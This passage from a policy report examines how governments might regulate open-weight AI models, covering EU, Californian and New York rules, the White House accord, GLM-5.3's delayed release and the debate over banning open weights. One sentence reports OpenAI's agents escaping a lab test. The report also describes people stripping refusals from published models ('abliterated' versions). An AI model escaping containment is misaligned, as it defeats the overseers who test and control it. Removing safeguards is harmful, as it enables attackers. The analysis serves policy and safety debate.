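| Fix or withdraw a dangerous version | The developer can replace it for everyone | Old copies stay in use |

A law that relies on monitoring would therefore either exclude open models or let their developers ignore most of it. Testing before release is the only duty on the list that developers of both open and closed models can fully meet.

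### What existing rules require

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document them, inform the businesses that build on them, respect copyright and summarise their training data. Under Article 53, a developer that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of those models, open or closed, must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect them against intruders.

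American states mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53 makes the largest developers publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, observes that governments have so far mostly enforced transparency and left technical measures to developers.

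| Rule | Main requirement | Who must meet it | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (systemic risk) | Test, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Developers above 10²⁵ operations, or whose models the Commission designates | European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; some duties only above $500 million in revenue | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
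| New York RAISE Act | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | Similar | A new state office and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| US executive order, June 2026 | 30 days' access before release | Developers who agree | Federal agencies | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls and outside audits | Six signatories | Auditors and board committees | None |

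A threshold in computing operations is easy to measure, but it can miss capable models. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion of them at a time, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. It would therefore reach the European threshold after

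10²⁵ / (6 × 40 × 10⁹) ≈ 42 trillion tokens.

Z.ai reported 28.5 trillion tokens for the first model in the GLM-5 family, about two-thirds of that. Later training also counts, so GLM-5.3 could be above or below the European threshold. It is almost certainly below the American thresholds, which are ten times higher. The Commission can still designate a model below its threshold, whereas California's definition relies on the threshold alone.

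The June order instead encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days with a model before its release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, as Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports. Part of the order's purpose, according to its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, is to harden public and private computer systems. Developers can decline, but when they take part, the order gives defenders access first, which suits open models because it happens before anyone can download the weights.

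On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord, summarised in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, work with an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it adds no regulatory requirements.

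The accord has auditors assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Each company decides what its controls are meant to do, so one with undemanding controls could pass while a stricter company fails. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories didn't agree on a common auditor or test method, though they will meet to write standards. They also accepted that turning the accord into law might make sense.

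Browser makers could remove Symantec because outsiders could measure its compliance, someone could enforce the rules, and the browser makers could withdraw their trust. The accord has none of these features yet. The European rules come closest, with an outside enforcer and fines. A company with a turnover of $65 billion could be fined nearly $2 billion in Europe, compared with $1 million for one violation in California.

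### What counts as passing a test

Even a strong enforcer needs a definition of failure. The Next Web reported that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks SaferAI set. CAISI found that the same model refused some sensitive biology questions. The two used different tests, so both findings can be right, but a law that only required a model to refuse "dangerous requests" would let a developer choose the more flattering test.

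A requirement that a model must not "significantly help" attackers is vague unless it says which attackers. Zhang proposes that testers describe the attacker in advance by technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model that doesn't help a state laboratory may help a biology graduate with $10,000 and a year to spare a lot. If every developer tested against the same few profiles, a regulator could compare the results.

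Comparable results may still be expensive to obtain. Suppose a baseline forbids models that raise novices' success rate at a laboratory task by half, from 6.6% to 9.9%. A trial would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Active Site's trial of mid-2025 models had 153 people in total. Regulators will therefore mostly rely on written questions and simulated attacks, which are cheaper but measure the harm only indirectly.

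Tests are also better at detecting danger than at ruling it out, a limitation Zhang takes from machine-learning professor David Krueger's evidence to Canada's House of Commons. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. The developer of a closed model can respond to such doubt by monitoring its use after release and cutting off access if something goes wrong, but the developer of an open model can't withdraw the weights once they are published. So even if the same test applies to open and closed models, it would be reasonable to require a clearer result before a developer publishes weights.

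### After the weights are out

Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. It could do so because Claude runs on computers that Anthropic oversees.

Z.ai has no such control over GLM-5.3. The model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), shows about 410,000 downloads in a month and links to 37 compressed versions. One person may download a model several times, so this isn't a count of users. But if 50,000 people had a copy and a recall reached 99% of them, 500 would still have one. That would be an excellent result for a faulty car, but anyone who still has a dangerous model can duplicate it in an afternoon.

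The European Commission's power to order a withdrawal has the same limit. The Commission can make a developer stop offering a model, but it can't delete copies people have already downloaded. People who alter a model also mostly escape the rules for developers. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes responsible as its provider only if the change takes more than about a third of the original training computation. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. CBS News searched Hugging Face for "abliterated", a term for models altered this way, and found more than 8,000.

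Testing an open model is useful if it measures what the model can do after experts have removed its safeguards and trained it further, which is roughly how OpenAI tested gpt-oss before publishing it. If the altered model still can't help an attacker, it doesn't matter that the safeguards can be removed. Tech Policy Press wants government review to cover open models, though it reports a common argument that testing them is pointless because criminals will use a version without the tested safeguards. That argument is a good reason not to test how often an open model refuses, but it doesn't apply to tests of what the altered model can do.

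A baseline can also bind the companies that host open models. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, GLM-5.3 needs about 375 gigabytes of memory, so many people will rent access instead of running it themselves. A host can check its customers, keep records and close accounts, much as Anthropic does. It can also refuse to distribute altered copies, though researchers use some of those for legitimate work. Determined attackers would go elsewhere, but opportunists might not bother. In Commey's calculations, the best policy depended heavily on the amount of opportunistic misuse.

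A third option is to set rules for organisations that use a model in their own products. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation argues in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* that a business must secure the whole system it deploys, whether the model inside is open or closed. These rules could limit what an assistant may do without approval. They would prevent accidents and hijackings, but they wouldn't stop an attacker who runs the model on their own computer.

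### Project Glasswing and the GLM-5.3 delay

Anthropic and Z.ai have each tried a release condition that no law required. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders instead of the public. Fortune (2026) described the defenders as a small group of trusted partners, such as large technology companies and banks, and Anthropic added another 150 organisations in June.

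The programme benefits more people than its number of partners suggests, because a fix by Mozilla protects everyone who updates Firefox. But a hospital that wrote its own booking system gets no help if neither it nor its suppliers are in the programme. Anthropic says the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, but that figure doesn't measure how many repairs reached users. Anthropic also chooses the partners, some of which compete with companies it left out.

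Z.ai's condition was temporary. On 14 August it announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. *GLM-5.3*, a technical analysis by the Italian company noze, dates the weights' release to 25 August, while other reports give 28 August, so the delay lasted 11 to 14 days. During that time, Z.ai reserved the most sensitive attack features for approved security partners, according to eWeek. It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, which helps volunteers who couldn't run the model.

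Little is known about what the delay achieved. Axios reported that Z.ai's list of more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them high or critical, appeared on the day the delay began, so partners didn't find those flaws during the two weeks. The model card gives results from 16 capability tests of GLM-5.3 but none from the safety evaluation. Outsiders therefore can't tell what result, if any, would have led Z.ai to keep the weights private.

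The licence also requires hosts with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a security review by Z.ai before they sell access to the model. Z.ai decides what the review covers. Companies that large have assets and a reputation to lose, so Z.ai could probably enforce the term. But they are also the most likely to have security teams already, while a small host with no customer checks can use the model freely. The clause may also serve a commercial purpose, since it gives Z.ai a say in how the biggest cloud companies sell its model.

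GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version, has an ordinary MIT licence without this condition. By 2 September people had downloaded it about 441,000 times, compared with 94,000 for the full model, according to noze.

European law could even discourage such clauses. The Commission's guidelines deny the open-source exemption to models whose licences restrict who may use them, except through narrow safety terms. A review that depends on revenue and covers whatever the licensor decides probably doesn't qualify as a narrow safety term. GLM-5.3 would then lose the exemption because of its security condition, while the unrestricted Flash version could keep it. If both models count as posing systemic risk, neither gets the exemption.

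### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026, soon after Moonshot released Kimi K3, American officials considered action against open models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the options included sanctions on Chinese labs accused of distillation, which here means training a model on a rival's answers without permission. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded with an open letter against a ban.

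The letter first appeared on 24 July with 25 signatories, in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). PPC Land counted 77 organisations by 27 July. Microsoft's online copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 by 3 August, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

The signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. They still oppose a ban because attackers will use advanced AI and defenders need models of similar strength. They add that outsiders can find weaknesses in open models and develop safeguards for them, whereas a closed model can fail without outsiders noticing. If everyone depends on a few closed models, each one is also a single point of failure.

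Hugging Face's investigation of the July intrusion showed that the point about dependence is sound. The point about safeguards is weaker because attackers can keep using the old version of a model, as Seger and colleagues warned.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban. In his post for Anthropic, he calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese ones wouldn't affect the likely attackers. But he doesn't accept that wide access necessarily helps defenders more. He fears that a capable model could quickly help someone weaponise a virus, while developing a defence would take years. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks in all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with less capable ones exempt.

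The two sides disagree less about testing than about what should happen before there is evidence of harm. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which works for harms that a society can observe and then correct. But once anyone can download a model, a rule triggered only by harm outside the laboratory comes too late to keep the weights private. If a failed test counts as a demonstration, though, the signatories' position is close to Amodei's. His post doesn't specify what result should block a release, and if failing a compulsory test had no consequence, developers would only have a duty to disclose.

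Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and many of the other signatories host or build on them. Strict conditions for publishing weights would hurt Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic itself.

The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, thinks people are debating the wrong risk. He considers open weights the mildest of AI's risks and expects the first serious accident to happen inside a frontier lab, while staff test a new model. OpenAI's agents did escape from such a test in July. This is a strong argument for rules that apply before release. The accord's promise to monitor models during training addresses it, and California makes large developers report their assessments of risks from internal use. But lab accidents and attacks using published weights are separate dangers, and a baseline can cover both.

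Some developers hope to make the choice less stark. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes staged releases, help for defenders and research into separating dangerous abilities from general intelligence. Amodei also mentions research on training models in modules, which might make open weights safer. The filtering experiment in *Deep Ignorance* removed only about 8–9% of the training data, according to the University of Oxford. If filtering works in much larger models, a baseline could permit a model's useful abilities and prohibit the dangerous ones, at least in biology.

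Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests stricter conditions as models become more capable, with some weights perhaps available only to verified users. Verification would keep out opportunists, but would become less reliable as the group grows. If each of 1,000 verified organisations had a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%, compared with about 5% for 50 organisations.

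### Who can afford a baseline

Safety rules can unintentionally protect large companies from smaller competitors. Suppose the required tests cost $5 million per model. That is less than 0.01% of annual revenue for a company with $65 billion in revenue, but a quarter for a start-up with $20 million.

Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks has objected that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American vehicle-licensing offices known for their queues. Kahn (2026) replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. They do, but a thriving industry can still be hard to enter, as in aircraft manufacturing, where two companies make most of the world's large passenger aircraft.

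Exempting companies with low revenue, as California does for some duties, reduces this burden. But a small developer can publish weights as dangerous as a large developer's, so Amodei's exemption for less capable models fits the risk better. A government could also pay for small developers' tests, since AISI and CAISI already have the staff and methods to test open models.

Who writes the rules also matters. In August 2026 the White House discussed its voluntary framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading companies but kept the text private, which annoyed smaller labs (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it. Some secrecy is justifiable, because a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass.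 But developers can't prepare for requirements they haven't seen. The government could publish the requirements and keep the questions private, just as a safety filter's design can be public while its key stays secret.

The accord's promise of jointly written standards creates a similar problem, because its six signatories would be writing rules for a market they lead. The certificate authorities and browser makers also wrote their own baseline, but anyone could check compliance in public logs. Publishing audit results, with dangerous details removed, would let smaller developers and outside researchers check compliance in a similar way.

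### When the leading open models come from abroad

None of the Chinese companies behind the leading open models signed the accord. A purely American baseline could therefore stop an American company from publishing a model while attackers downloaded an equally capable Chinese one. In that case, the baseline would prevent little harm and would deprive American defenders of a model they might trust more.

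A rule that delayed the release of an American model would prevent more harm if that model were clearly ahead. Suppose an American company could publish a model in January and the first equally good Chinese one would appear in May. Delaying the American release would give defenders up to four months in which attackers had no open substitute. The benefit depends on the size of the American lead and on whether defenders use the model to repair their systems during that time.

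European law reaches further than the accord because it applies to foreign developers who offer their models in the EU. The Commission could fine Z.ai or order it to withdraw a model from the EU market. But a fine could be hard to collect from a company with few European assets, and Europeans could still download the weights from a site in China. A rule for hosts in Europe and America would be easier to enforce and would at least make casual misuse less convenient.

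A ban on using Chinese models would mostly affect legitimate businesses. Cybernews reports that the financial company Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers to Chinese open models. A ban might still make sense as a response to hidden flaws in the models or dependence on a foreign supplier, but it would not protect against criminals, for the reason Amodei gives.

Amodei prefers to limit China's access to advanced chips, which could slow developers that American law can't otherwise reach. He also thinks effective testing would have to be global and include China. He is cautiously hopeful about agreement on biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten China too. Agreement on cyberattacks may be harder, since governments use them against one another and may not want to share what their tests reveal.

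Without an agreement, governments can still test foreign models once the weights are public, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. That is too late to stop the release, but software makers can use the results to decide which kinds of flaws to fix first. If governments could test a model during a delay like Z.ai's, software makers would have the results before attackers had the model.
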